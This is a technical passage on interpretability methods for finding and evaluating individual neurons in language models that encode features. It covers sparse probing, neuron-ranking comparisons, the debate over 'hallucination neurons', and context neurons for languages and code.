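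Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied it to grammatical properties in 36 languages. They compared the final layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. About 35 BERT dimensions held most of the information they could extract about a property, compared with about 10 in fastText. With two dimensions, fastText yielded about twice as much information as BERT, but with 50 they were nearly equal. In English, two BERT dimensions separated past from present tense fairly well. These dimensions belong to a layer's output, not its MLP, so the counts are weak evidence of how many MLP neurons a property would need.

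The Gaussian assumption is the method's weak point. The estimated information sometimes fell as the researchers added dimensions. The true information cannot fall this way, so the model must have fitted some dimensions badly. The fit would probably be worse for MLP neurons, since GELU compresses most negative inputs into a narrow range near zero. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) avoids the assumption by training one set of probe parameters to work across many subsets of dimensions. The Gaussian probe tended to be more accurate with few dimensions, but the newer probes did far better with many.

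Greedy search can also fail because it never reverses a choice. Suppose there are six positives, and neuron D fires on 1, 2, 4 and 5, neuron E on 1, 2 and 3, and neuron F on 4, 5 and 6. The search takes D first because D covers the most positives. Adding either E or F then leaves one positive uncovered, even though E and F together cover all six.

### Removing neurons and proving optimality

Gurnee and colleagues proposed two methods. One, adaptive thresholding, works in the opposite direction from greedy search. It starts with a large set of neurons, trains a logistic probe with an elastic net, keeps the neurons with the largest absolute weights, and trains again on the smaller set. The remaining weights adjust after each cut, so one neuron can take over the share of another that was dropped. A single run produces a probe for every size on the schedule, which saves work when a researcher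 wants results for many values of k. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best subset, because a neuron dropped early cannot return even if it would have been useful later.

Optimal sparse probing can provide a guarantee. It trains a support vector machine, a linear classifier with the loss $\max(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot a_i+c))$ and a squared penalty on the weights. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the probe may use neuron $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $L(s)$ be the lowest penalized loss that a probe with those neurons can reach. $L$ is a convex function once one extends it to fractional values of $s$, so a plane that touches it at one subset never rises above it elsewhere:

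$$L(s)\ \ge\ L(s^{(t)})+g^{(t)}\cdot(s-s^{(t)}),$$

where $g^{(t)}$ is the slope at subset $s^{(t)}$. Training on one subset therefore gives a lower limit on the loss of all the others. The algorithm collects these limits, called cutting planes, and uses an integer-programming solver to find the subset that looks most promising under all of them. It trains on that subset, adds a new plane and repeats. When the lowest limit over all subsets meets the lowest loss found so far, no other subset of that size can do better.

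In practice, the guarantee is limited. To keep the computation manageable, Gurnee and colleagues gave the algorithm only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger k. If neuron A had 50 near-copies, they could fill this shortlist and exclude C before the search began. The proof also covers only the penalized loss on training data, and the penalty often has to be high for the algorithm to finish quickly, so a different subset can have a higher F1 on new examples.

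### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of these methods on all their Pythia models and features. For every combination they took the F1 on unseen data in the best layer, and then averaged the results:

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
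| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 probe weights | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The methods that select neurons deliberately differ by at most about two percentage points. Those that consider neurons jointly gain an advantage as k grows, as expected if scoring neurons one at a time selects duplicates. But at k = 8 the L1 probe beats mean difference by only 1.6 points, which suggests that duplicates seldom do as much harm on these datasets as in the example with A, B and C. Because this is an average over many features, duplicates could still do that much harm for some of them.

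All the methods also started from a shortlist of the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in a layer. This makes the methods look more alike, because the shortlist might leave out a neuron that only mutual information could find. The shortlist also helps explain why eight random neurons did so well.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reran the comparison between mean difference and L1 weights in Pythia 70M and found the opposite order. The L1 method was better at low k, and mean difference generally overtook it between k = 5 and k = 10. The test sentences came from an artificial grammar that controlled how often two concepts occurred together, and the metric was correlation with the labels instead of F1. Neither method is reliably better for a given k, so a researcher who cares about a difference of one or two points should try both on their own data.

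For larger sets, selection may not help. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) trains probes on MLP neurons to detect factual errors in a model's answers, and compares selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On the question-answering dataset TriviaQA, probes on the selected neurons did better in every model and at every set size. But in another comparison, their advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons in a Mistral model and 128 in a Llama model, and they had no advantage in a Qwen model. When the signal is spread widely enough, a probe on a few hundred random neurons can recover much of it.

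### Does agreement show that a ranking is right?

Good accuracy is weak evidence that a method found the right neurons, because a classifier can learn a task from many different sets. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, showed this for parts of speech in BERT, where each layer's output has 768 dimensions. A classifier on 100 random dimensions was 92% accurate, compared with 95% to 98% for 100 dimensions chosen by various methods. The researchers therefore proposed scoring a method by how well its choices agree with those of other methods. If $S_m$ is the set of top dimensions according to method $m$, and there are $M$ methods, then

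$$\mathrm{AvgOverlap}(m)=\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m'\neq m}\frac{|S_m\cap S_{m'}|}{|S_m\cup S_{m'}|}.$$

A second measure, NeuronVote, merges the rankings into one, with more credit for higher positions, and computes the overlap with the result. These are the averages for parts of speech in BERT:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
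| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Probe with squared penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap of high activations with the concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe, greedy | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues concluded that mean difference is the most reliable method. They considered its agreement with the L1 and elastic-net probes especially strong evidence because the methods work so differently. The agreement is less surprising given that their datasets had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With balanced classes, the first neuron to receive a nonzero weight as an L1 penalty weakens is the one with the largest mean difference. Mean difference and L1 therefore have to agree on the top neuron when the penalty is strong enough, whether or not that neuron belongs in the best subset.

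Agreement can even favor the wrong answer. In the example with A, B and C, mean difference, the F-statistic and mutual information all choose A and B, so they agree perfectly. A method that correctly chooses A and C has an overlap of only one third with each of them and would come last. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" and that a method that finds different neurons would score badly. The overlap therefore can't show whether the Gaussian probe scores low because it finds complementary dimensions that the others miss or because its assumption about the data is wrong.

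The scores show that every method overlaps with the others far more than a random selection does, but the amount of agreement varies with the task. When Blicharz and Grunwald compared L1 selection with a ranking of single coordinates, the Jaccard overlap was only 0.05 to 0.19. For most of the text generators, the low overlap is partly because the single-coordinate ranking selected several times as many coordinates. For text by GPT-2, however, the two sets were nearly the same size, with 85 and 86 coordinates, and they shared at most 27. Better evidence about a ranking has to come from outside the rankings, for example from interventions on the model.

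### Choosing a method for the purpose

Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference for a first scan over many features and layers, because it takes almost no compute and loses little accuracy. In models with gated neurons, the researcher should split the neurons by sign first. Adaptive thresholding suits studies of how performance changes over a wide range of k. Optimal sparse probing is worth the extra compute when the researcher wants to claim that no other small set of neurons does better. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using it after a fast method has narrowed down the layers and neurons. When k is 1, it is enough to test every neuron.

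Methods that skip duplicates, such as L1 or greedy selection, suit a researcher who wants a compact set of neurons that predicts the feature. Mean difference and the elastic net are more suitable for someone who plans to ablate the neurons. They need the duplicates too, since removing one neuron changes little if another still carries the same signal. With any method, it helps to repeat the selection on different samples. Blicharz and Grunwald, for instance, called a coordinate stable only if it appeared in at least 80% of 15 runs.

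All these methods rank neurons by how well they predict a label. To find the neurons that produce a certain output, a researcher can instead use gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study subject-verb agreement and found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behavior.

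## Why a selected neuron may not be the important one

Every selection method ranks some neuron first, whether or not the network relies on it. A high-ranked neuron may matter less than its rank suggests for five common reasons. The method may rank it highly because of the scale of its activations. The researcher may have judged the ranking by a classifier that does well with almost any neurons. The neuron may carry information that a probe can read but the network does not use. Its correlation with the concept may be a coincidence, found by searching hundreds of thousands of neurons. Or the method may have kept it from a group of nearly identical neurons and dropped the rest.

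### The scale of an activation

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, while a second neuron has activations of 10 and 0. Both carry the same information about the feature. A probe that uses only the first neuron, with a weight of 4 and a constant of −2, outputs 2 for positive examples and −2 for negative ones. A probe that uses only the second neuron produces the same outputs with a weight of 0.4 and the same constant. If a researcher compared the weights, the first neuron would look ten times as important.

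The order reverses when a single probe reads both neurons. To produce the same outputs, its weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{small}}+10\,w_{\text{large}}=4.$$

L1 penalties, squared penalties and mean difference all favor the large neuron for reasons unrelated to the feature. An L1 penalty is $4\lambda$ if the small neuron has all the weight and $0.4\lambda$ if the large one does, so the large neuron gets all the weight. A squared penalty gives the small neuron a weight of about 0.04 and the large one about 0.40. The mean difference is 1 for the small neuron and 10 for the large one.

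The scale of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary. If we multiply the neuron's ungated input weights, $v_j$, by 10 and divide its output vector by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large, but the network computes exactly the same function. A ranking based on raw activations can therefore change without any change in the network's behavior.

Rescaling every neuron to the same variance removes the difference between the two neurons in the example. It also magnifies neurons that hardly vary and contribute almost nothing to the layer's output. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, instead use a metric called CETT, which measures a neuron's share of that output. If $u_j$ is the neuron's output vector and $m$ is the output of the whole MLP at that token, then

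$$\mathrm{CETT}_j=\frac{\lVert a_j u_j\rVert_2}{\lVert m\rVert_2}.$$

Multiplying $a_j$ by 10 and dividing $u_j$ by 10 leaves the CETT value unchanged. But CETT discards the sign of the activation, so a gated neuron whose activation is 3 for one input and −3 for another gets the same value for both.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often train a probe, use it to rank neurons, and then cite the same probe's accuracy on the top k neurons as evidence that the ranking is good. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) pointed out that this accuracy depends on both the ranking and the classifier, and that a strong classifier can make up for a poor ranking.

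To separate the two, they combined rankings from one method with classifiers from another. They studied 13 grammatical properties, such as tense and gender, in nine languages, using layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. This gave 156 combinations of language, property and layer. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of a word's representation, not MLP neurons.

Two of their rankings came from existing methods, the weights of a linear probe and the greedy search with a Gaussian probe. The third, which they call Probeless, needs no classifier. If $q_j(z)$ is the average of coordinate $j$ over all words with the value $z$ of a property, such as past for tense, the score is

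$$r_j=\sum_{z,z'}\bigl|q_j(z)-q_j(z')\bigr|.$$

For a property with two values, this gives the same ranking as mean difference, and it depends on scale in the same way. Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking, putting the lowest-ranked neurons first, and added a random order. They tested all seven orders with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier.

In almost half of the 156 cases, the original rankings beat the random order, which beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of classifier could affect the results more than the ranking did. Sometimes, once the classifiers used more than a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian classifier did better with random neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear classifier did with the top neurons in its own ranking. In other cases, the Gaussian classifier modeled the data so badly that the linear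 classifier beat it with random neurons or a reversed ranking. Testing each ranking only with its own classifier would have led to the wrong conclusion about the rankings in these cases.

Part of the Gaussian classifier's advantage came from memorizing words. Antverg and Belinkov checked this with a control task that gives each word a random label, which stays the same every time the word occurs. A classifier can do well on this task only by memorizing each word's label. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. With enough neurons, the Gaussian classifier was less selective than the linear one under every ranking. Its advantage over the linear classifier was especially common for parts of speech, where many labels, such as pronoun and determiner, cover a small, fixed set of words that a classifier can memorize.

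Rankings can be compared more fairly by using the same classifier for each. With small sets of neurons, the linear classifier was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but its own ranking was better with larger sets. With the Probeless ranking, it was usually less accurate than with either.

### Information that the network does not use

Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the top neurons in each ranking by changing them in a word's representation and checking which word the model predicted. Setting neurons to zero had little effect. They could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without making the model's predictions worse. In some cases, removing the lowest-ranked neurons worked better than removing the highest-ranked ones.

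They had more success when they moved the neurons toward the values typical of another label. To change a word from value $z$ to value $z'$, they set

$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+\alpha_j\bigl(q_j(z')-q_j(z)\bigr)$$

for the top k neurons, where $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. They counted a success when the predicted word kept its dictionary form but changed the property in question, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, moving the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the predictions into errors, and 37% of all predictions were successes of this kind. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced errors in 1% of predictions and no successes.

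These are the success rates in layer 12 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons in parentheses:

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which gave the best accuracy with small sets of neurons, usually did worst here, while Probeless usually did best. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a representation encodes and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same.

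However, the comparison gives Probeless an advantage, because the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by the size of that difference. For a property with two values, its selection therefore produces the largest total change possible with a given number of neurons. Probeless also caused many more errors of other kinds. Some of its success may come from changing the representation more, not from finding the neurons that the model relies on most. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

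Gurnee and colleagues responded to the first of these two criticisms with optimal sparse probing. If a solver proves that no other set of k neurons gives a lower loss, then a poor ranking of neurons can neither cause a low score nor be masked by a strong classifier. They add that a probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorize.

In practice their proofs were limited and often incomplete, but even a complete proof would leave two problems. The first is that more than one set may be optimal. In the earlier example, neurons A and B are identical, so A and C are an optimal pair and so are B and C, but the solver returns only one pair. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsest probe can miss redundant neurons, and they recommend removing the neurons it finds and searching again.

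The proof also concerns only prediction, so it doesn't establish whether the network uses the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in Pythia that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. But ablating these neurons one at a time hardly changed the model's ability to answer questions about such facts. The researchers suggest that these neurons may only respond to a fact the model computed earlier, or that other neurons may serve as backups.

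### Matches by chance

A large enough search will find neurons that fit a small dataset by coincidence. Suppose a researcher has 20 labeled tokens, and that each neuron fires or stays silent on each token as if by an independent coin flip. The probability that a given neuron matches all 20 labels is $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Pythia 6.9B has 524,288 neurons, which is $2^{19}$, so the expected number of perfect matches is

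$$2^{19}\times 2^{-20}=0.5.$$

On average, 0.5 neurons fire in the right pattern, and the probability of finding at least one is about 39%. A linear probe can also use a neuron that is silent exactly when the feature is present, by giving it a negative weight. Counting these neurons doubles the expected number to 1 and raises the probability to about 63%. If the researcher accepts one mistake in 20, the expected number rises from 0.5 to 10.5, even without counting neurons that need a negative weight.

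The problem gets worse quickly with k. Suppose 10 of the 20 tokens are positive, and the probe predicts the feature whenever either of two neurons fires. At least one of the two must fire on each positive token (probability 3/4), and both must be silent on each negative token (probability 1/4). A given pair therefore fits all the labels with probability $(3/4)^{10}(1/4)^{10}$, or about one in 19 million. A layer has about 134 million pairs, so about seven will fit by chance. The expected number of single neurons in the same layer that fit by chance is 0.016.

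More data solves this problem. With 40 tokens instead of 20, the chance that at least one neuron matches perfectly by luck falls to about one in two million. Testing on new examples also works, because a neuron that matched by luck will be right on only about half of them. Gurnee and colleagues used 28,084 text sequences in their language dataset and tested their probes on examples not used to train them, so chance matches are not a serious concern there. They are a greater concern when features are rare or labels are expensive, because a researcher may have only a few dozen examples.

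The calculation also treats neurons and tokens as independent. Real neurons are correlated, so half a million of them amount to fewer separate attempts at a match, which makes a chance match less likely. Tokens from the same document also resemble each other, so they provide fewer separate tests, which has the opposite effect. If a researcher tries 32 layers and reports the one with the highest test score, that score will be slightly too high. An accurate estimate requires examples that weren't used to choose the layer.

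*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging demonstration in which a dead salmon appeared to show brain activity when the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that AI interpretability also has deeper problems, noting that probes and several other methods can produce plausible findings even in networks with random weights.

New test examples may not expose these false findings, because an untrained network still passes along information about its input. For example, random weights might make a neuron respond to a common French word, and that neuron would also help identify French in new text. Training the same probe on a randomly initialized copy of the network shows how much of the score depends on what the network learned.

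### An arbitrary choice among near-copies

The L1 penalty creates a different problem when neurons are correlated. If two neurons are identical, the penalty is the same whichever one the probe keeps, so the choice depends on details of the algorithm, such as the order in which it updates the weights.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but two can be so similar that the probe's choice between them depends on small chance differences between samples. You can't detect this from the probe's accuracy, which is almost the same with either neuron.

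The dispute over "H-Neurons" shows how much this can matter. Gao and colleagues use the term for neurons that predict whether a language model is hallucinating, that is, giving a plausible but false answer. They report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict this reliably.

To find these neurons, they had each model answer questions from TriviaQA ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly without admitting that it didn't know. They used GPT-4o to mark the words in each response that gave the answer, and averaged each neuron's CETT value separately over these words and over the rest of the response.

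Gao and colleagues trained an L1-penalized probe to separate the answer words of false responses from all other words in the responses, including the answer words of correct ones. They chose this comparison to exclude neurons that respond to any factual claim or to general features of the text. The H-Neurons are those with positive weights in the probe. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

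In six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, the probes identified false answers to new TriviaQA questions with an accuracy of 70.1% to 83.6%. Probes on equally many random neurons reached 56.1% to 68.4%. The results for Gemma 3 4B also held up on other kinds of questions:

| Test questions | H-Neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| NQ-Open (questions from web searches) | 70.7% | 59.7% |
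| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 71.0% | 56.0% |
| Questions about things that don't exist | 71.9% | 56.9% |

The probes did not generalize everywhere. On questions about nonexistent things, the Llama 3.1 8B probe was only 43.1% accurate, below its random baseline of 50.6%. But in most cases the selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones. Gao and colleagues also found that multiplying the selected neurons' activations by larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and comply with harmful requests.

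A comparison with random neurons shows that the selected set is unusually informative. It cannot rule out other sets that are similarly informative, because a random draw of a few dozen neurons is unlikely to contain many near-copies of the selected ones.

### Five checks on the H-Neurons

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined this question in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model of the same size. They distinguish detection, which requires only that the chosen neurons predict the feature, from localization, the stronger claim that the feature resides in those neurons and not equally in others. They propose five checks for anyone who claims localization:

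- whether the selected neurons correlate strongly with neurons outside the set
- whether the selection stays the same when the researcher resamples the training data
- whether a probe with a squared (L2) penalty ranks the same neurons highly
- whether changing the selected neurons has more effect than changing random neurons from the same layers
- whether the method selects the same neurons on other datasets and in other models

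Detection remained good on two of the three datasets. Cavus and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen false response a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with 0.5 being chance. The probes on Gemma scored 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, who reported accuracy and labelled responses differently. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so a question that the model always declined to answer would count as a hallucination. Their probes may therefore partly detect refusals.

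The first three checks raised doubts about localization on every dataset:

| Result in Gemma 3 4B | Warning level | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average Jaccard overlap across resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that are also at the top of the L2 ranking | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

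Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one highly correlated partner outside the set. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each neuron had almost 350,000 possible partners. With a few hundred examples, the highest correlation among that many unrelated neurons would typically be only about 0.3.

The low agreement with the L2 ranking fits the same explanation. A squared penalty spreads weight across a group of similar neurons, so each neuron in a large group gets little weight and may rank low. But the L1 probe's selection was far from random. For two sets of ten neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.47 means that they share about six, whereas two random sets of ten from Gemma's 348,160 neurons would almost never share any. The L1 probe seems to select from a limited pool of neurons, but not the same ones each time.

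Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the warning levels are rules of thumb. Two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half of their variance, so one may be a poor substitute for the other. A more direct test, which none of the five checks includes, would be to remove the selected neurons and train a new probe on the rest, as Donnelly and Roegiest did with the sentiment neuron. If accuracy hardly changed, that would show that the other neurons contain enough information to replace the selected ones.

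The intervention gave only weak evidence that the selected neurons are special. Cavus and colleagues had Gemma answer 500 TriviaQA questions under each condition, with five random seeds. Setting the nine neurons from their main TriviaQA run to zero lowered the share of correct answers from 0.496 to 0.472. Setting nine random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 0.482. More than half of the drop therefore also occurred with random neurons, and the remaining difference is one percentage point, or about five questions in 500.

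Cavus and colleagues report that the effect is statistically significant and exceeds the random baseline. But their significance test compares the model with the selected neurons set to zero to the unchanged model, so it does not test whether the selected neurons matter more than random ones. In MedGemma, on BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 0.486 to 0.477, while suppressing random neurons raised it to 0.504. The random neurons had twice as large an effect, in the opposite direction. The drop in accuracy is also surprising, since one might expect a model to make fewer mistakes without neurons that cause false answers.

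Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, reached a similar result with five other models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they retrained their L1 probes with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467. In the three models where they tried it, setting the selected neurons to zero changed the rate of false answers by only 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They describe the neurons as diagnostic markers that are not sufficient to control hallucination. This does not directly contradict the intervention results of Gao and colleagues, who measured compliance with false premises and harmful requests instead of factual accuracy.

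### What detection is good for without localization

Someone who only wants to flag likely hallucinations doesn't need to know whether the selected neurons are unique. If ten neurons predict false answers on new data, the probe is useful even if another ten would have worked equally well. It needs only a few activations, which the model computes anyway. Redundancy may even help, since it suggests that the signal is easy to find.

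The results on transfer between datasets support this view. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on NQ-Open that reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the sets of neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. A probe can thus work on a new dataset using neurons that a search there would not select. However, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was only 0.540 on BioASQ. It ranked the responses in roughly the right order, but its threshold was wrong for the new data, so a user would need some labeled examples from the new domain to reset it.

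A probe can fail altogether on more distant domains. Vaddi and Vaddi tested transfer among general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. AUROC averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. In one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgments, so it tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. The domains may differ in more than subject matter, because Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment in financial news. Anyone using such a detector should test it on the kind of question it will face.

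The selected neurons can also be starting points for further research. Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was among the neurons selected from Gemma for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and from MedGemma for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest studying it further, but note that it may only represent a larger group of correlated neurons. If so, it is better to study the group, which a researcher can find by searching for neurons that correlate with the selected one.

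Detection alone is a poor basis for trying to remove information from a model, even when the selection is stable. Blicharz and Grunwald looked for signs of AI-generated text in BERT and found 45 to 62 stable coordinates for each text generator. A probe using only these coordinates was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, close to the 90.5% to 98.8% of a probe using all 9,216.

Yet when Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected coordinates with their average values, the full probe largely kept its accuracy, because the remaining coordinates carried much of the same information. The selected coordinates still influenced the probe, since copying their values from AI-generated texts into human ones changed its classification of 1% to 8% of the human texts, at least about ten times as often as copying the same number of random coordinates. These interventions changed only the probe's input, so they do not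 show what BERT itself uses.

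## Context neurons and the test for a neuron with one meaning

A neuron can predict a feature perfectly on one dataset and still respond to something else in other text. Calling it monosemantic is a claim about all text. Let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of neuron $j$ on the last token of a text $x$. The neuron is monosemantic for a feature if, for some threshold $\theta$,

$$a_j(x)>\theta\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\text{the feature is present at that token}$$

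for every text the model could receive. A gated neuron must also have no second meaning at its negative extreme.

To show that a neuron is monosemantic, a researcher has to rule out every trigger but one, which is much harder than finding that one.

### Neurons for French, Go code and patents

Gurnee and colleagues thought the neurons most likely to have one meaning were context neurons, which are active on most tokens of one kind of text. The language of a passage affects the prediction of nearly every token in it, so interference from other features would harm many predictions. The model also has to infer the language from many small clues, so the evidence varies in strength, and interference could easily look like weak evidence that the text is French.

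They searched three datasets of 512-token sequences: the parliamentary proceedings in nine languages, 5,397 GitHub source files in nine programming languages, and 8,413 passages from nine sources, including US patent documents. They labeled the source files with language-recognition software and kept only those it classified with more than 90% confidence. They ignored the first 50 tokens of each file, which often contain license text.

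Gurnee and colleagues trained one-neuron probes on each neuron's average activation over a sequence, then recorded the best neurons' activations on every token. Some neurons were active almost only on French, others on Go code or patent text. The clearest evidence came from comparing the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B responds to it only in Go code. The neuron's response must therefore depend on the surrounding text as well as the word. The researchers suggest that these neurons help the model distinguish between uses of a token, such as "die" in English and in German.

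### Ablating a context neuron

To see whether the models use these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero on every token and measured the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in other contexts. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the increase was only 0.2%.

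The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect is 40 times smaller. This match may be a coincidence, since it comes from one neuron in each of two models, but there are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in a larger model. The larger model may have other French neurons that carry the same signal, or more specialized ones that together cover most French text. It may also be better at inferring the language from earlier tokens without this neuron, or each of its neurons may contribute less. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

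Experiments on groups of neurons also suggest a difference between small and large models. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) increased the activations of all the neurons that a selection method had linked to a language. Amplifying the neurons for the text's own language modestly improved predictions in most languages, while amplifying those for another language tended to worsen predictions. Predictions worsened more in smaller models, perhaps because these models concentrate a language's identity in fewer neurons.

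None of this implies that the French neuron in the larger model has several meanings, only that the model depends on it less.

### How a German neuron becomes important

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) followed a German context neuron through the training of Pythia 70M. At many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), they trained a one-neuron probe on every neuron to distinguish German from English, using 10,000 activations for each language.

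Neuron 669 in layer 3 reached an F1 of 0.90 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. To measure its importance, the researchers fixed it at its average value on English text, which removes the information that the text is German but keeps any constant contribution that later layers rely on. This raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, but by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. The probe's score was therefore high long before the model came to depend on the neuron.

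Another 228 or so neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them gained this ability around checkpoint 10 and had lost it by checkpoint 15. Ablating most of them never noticeably changed the loss. Quirke and colleagues don't know why the model forms so many German detectors that it barely uses.

The researchers then separated the neuron's direct effect from its indirect effect. The direct effect is how the neuron's output vector changes the final prediction without going through any later layer. To isolate it, they ablated the neuron but gave all later layers the activations they had in a normal run. They found that the neuron directly raises the probability of common German tokens and hardly affects common English ones.

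The indirect effect works through later layers, where some neurons detect the beginning of a German three-token sequence and predict how it continues, but only if the German neuron is active. The researchers tested this on 189 such sequences, each placed after 20 randomly chosen common German tokens. In the finished model, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences. They had chosen sequences that depend strongly on the neuron, so the result doesn't apply to German sequences in general.

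The model had learned to predict these sequences around checkpoint 10, before its predictions depended on the German neuron. The dependence then grew gradually, although the predictions improved only slightly. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this dependence reduces interference, because a detector that works only in German text is less likely to respond to something unrelated in English.

These results show that later neurons use the German neuron's activity as a sign that the text is German. That is good evidence about the neuron's main meaning, but weaker evidence that it has no other meaning. The probes compared German only with English, so a neuron that also fired on Dutch would have scored just as well. The earlier comparison across nine languages, which included Dutch and Swedish, is a better test of whether the neuron has other meanings.

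### Neurons that recur across models

A neuron that appears in separately trained models is less likely to be an arbitrary mixture of features. In their 2024 study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues expected these universal neurons to be monosemantic more often than others. They compared activations over 100 million tokens. About 1.3% of neurons in Pythia 160M met their threshold for universality, nearly the same share as in GPT-2 medium.

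Before the GELU, a typical universal neuron has a negative value on most tokens and a very high value on a few. The values of other neurons usually follow a bell curve. A monosemantic neuron for an uncommon feature should have the same pattern as a universal neuron, but so should a neuron that responds to three unrelated features, if all three are uncommon. The pattern therefore shows that a neuron responds selectively, but it doesn't show that the neuron has only one meaning.

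The researchers also wrote several hundred automatic tests for possible meanings. If $v$ is a neuron's activation, $y$ a yes-or-no label such as "this token contains a digit", and $\beta$ the share of tokens with the label, the score is

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The score is 1 if the label accounts for all the variation in the activation and 0 if it accounts for none.

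The most common universal neurons fire on a particular word or part of a word. Others respond to the previous token, to the position in the text or to grammatical features such as negation. Some are context neurons, including one for medical text and many that fire on any non-English text. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that fires most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it.

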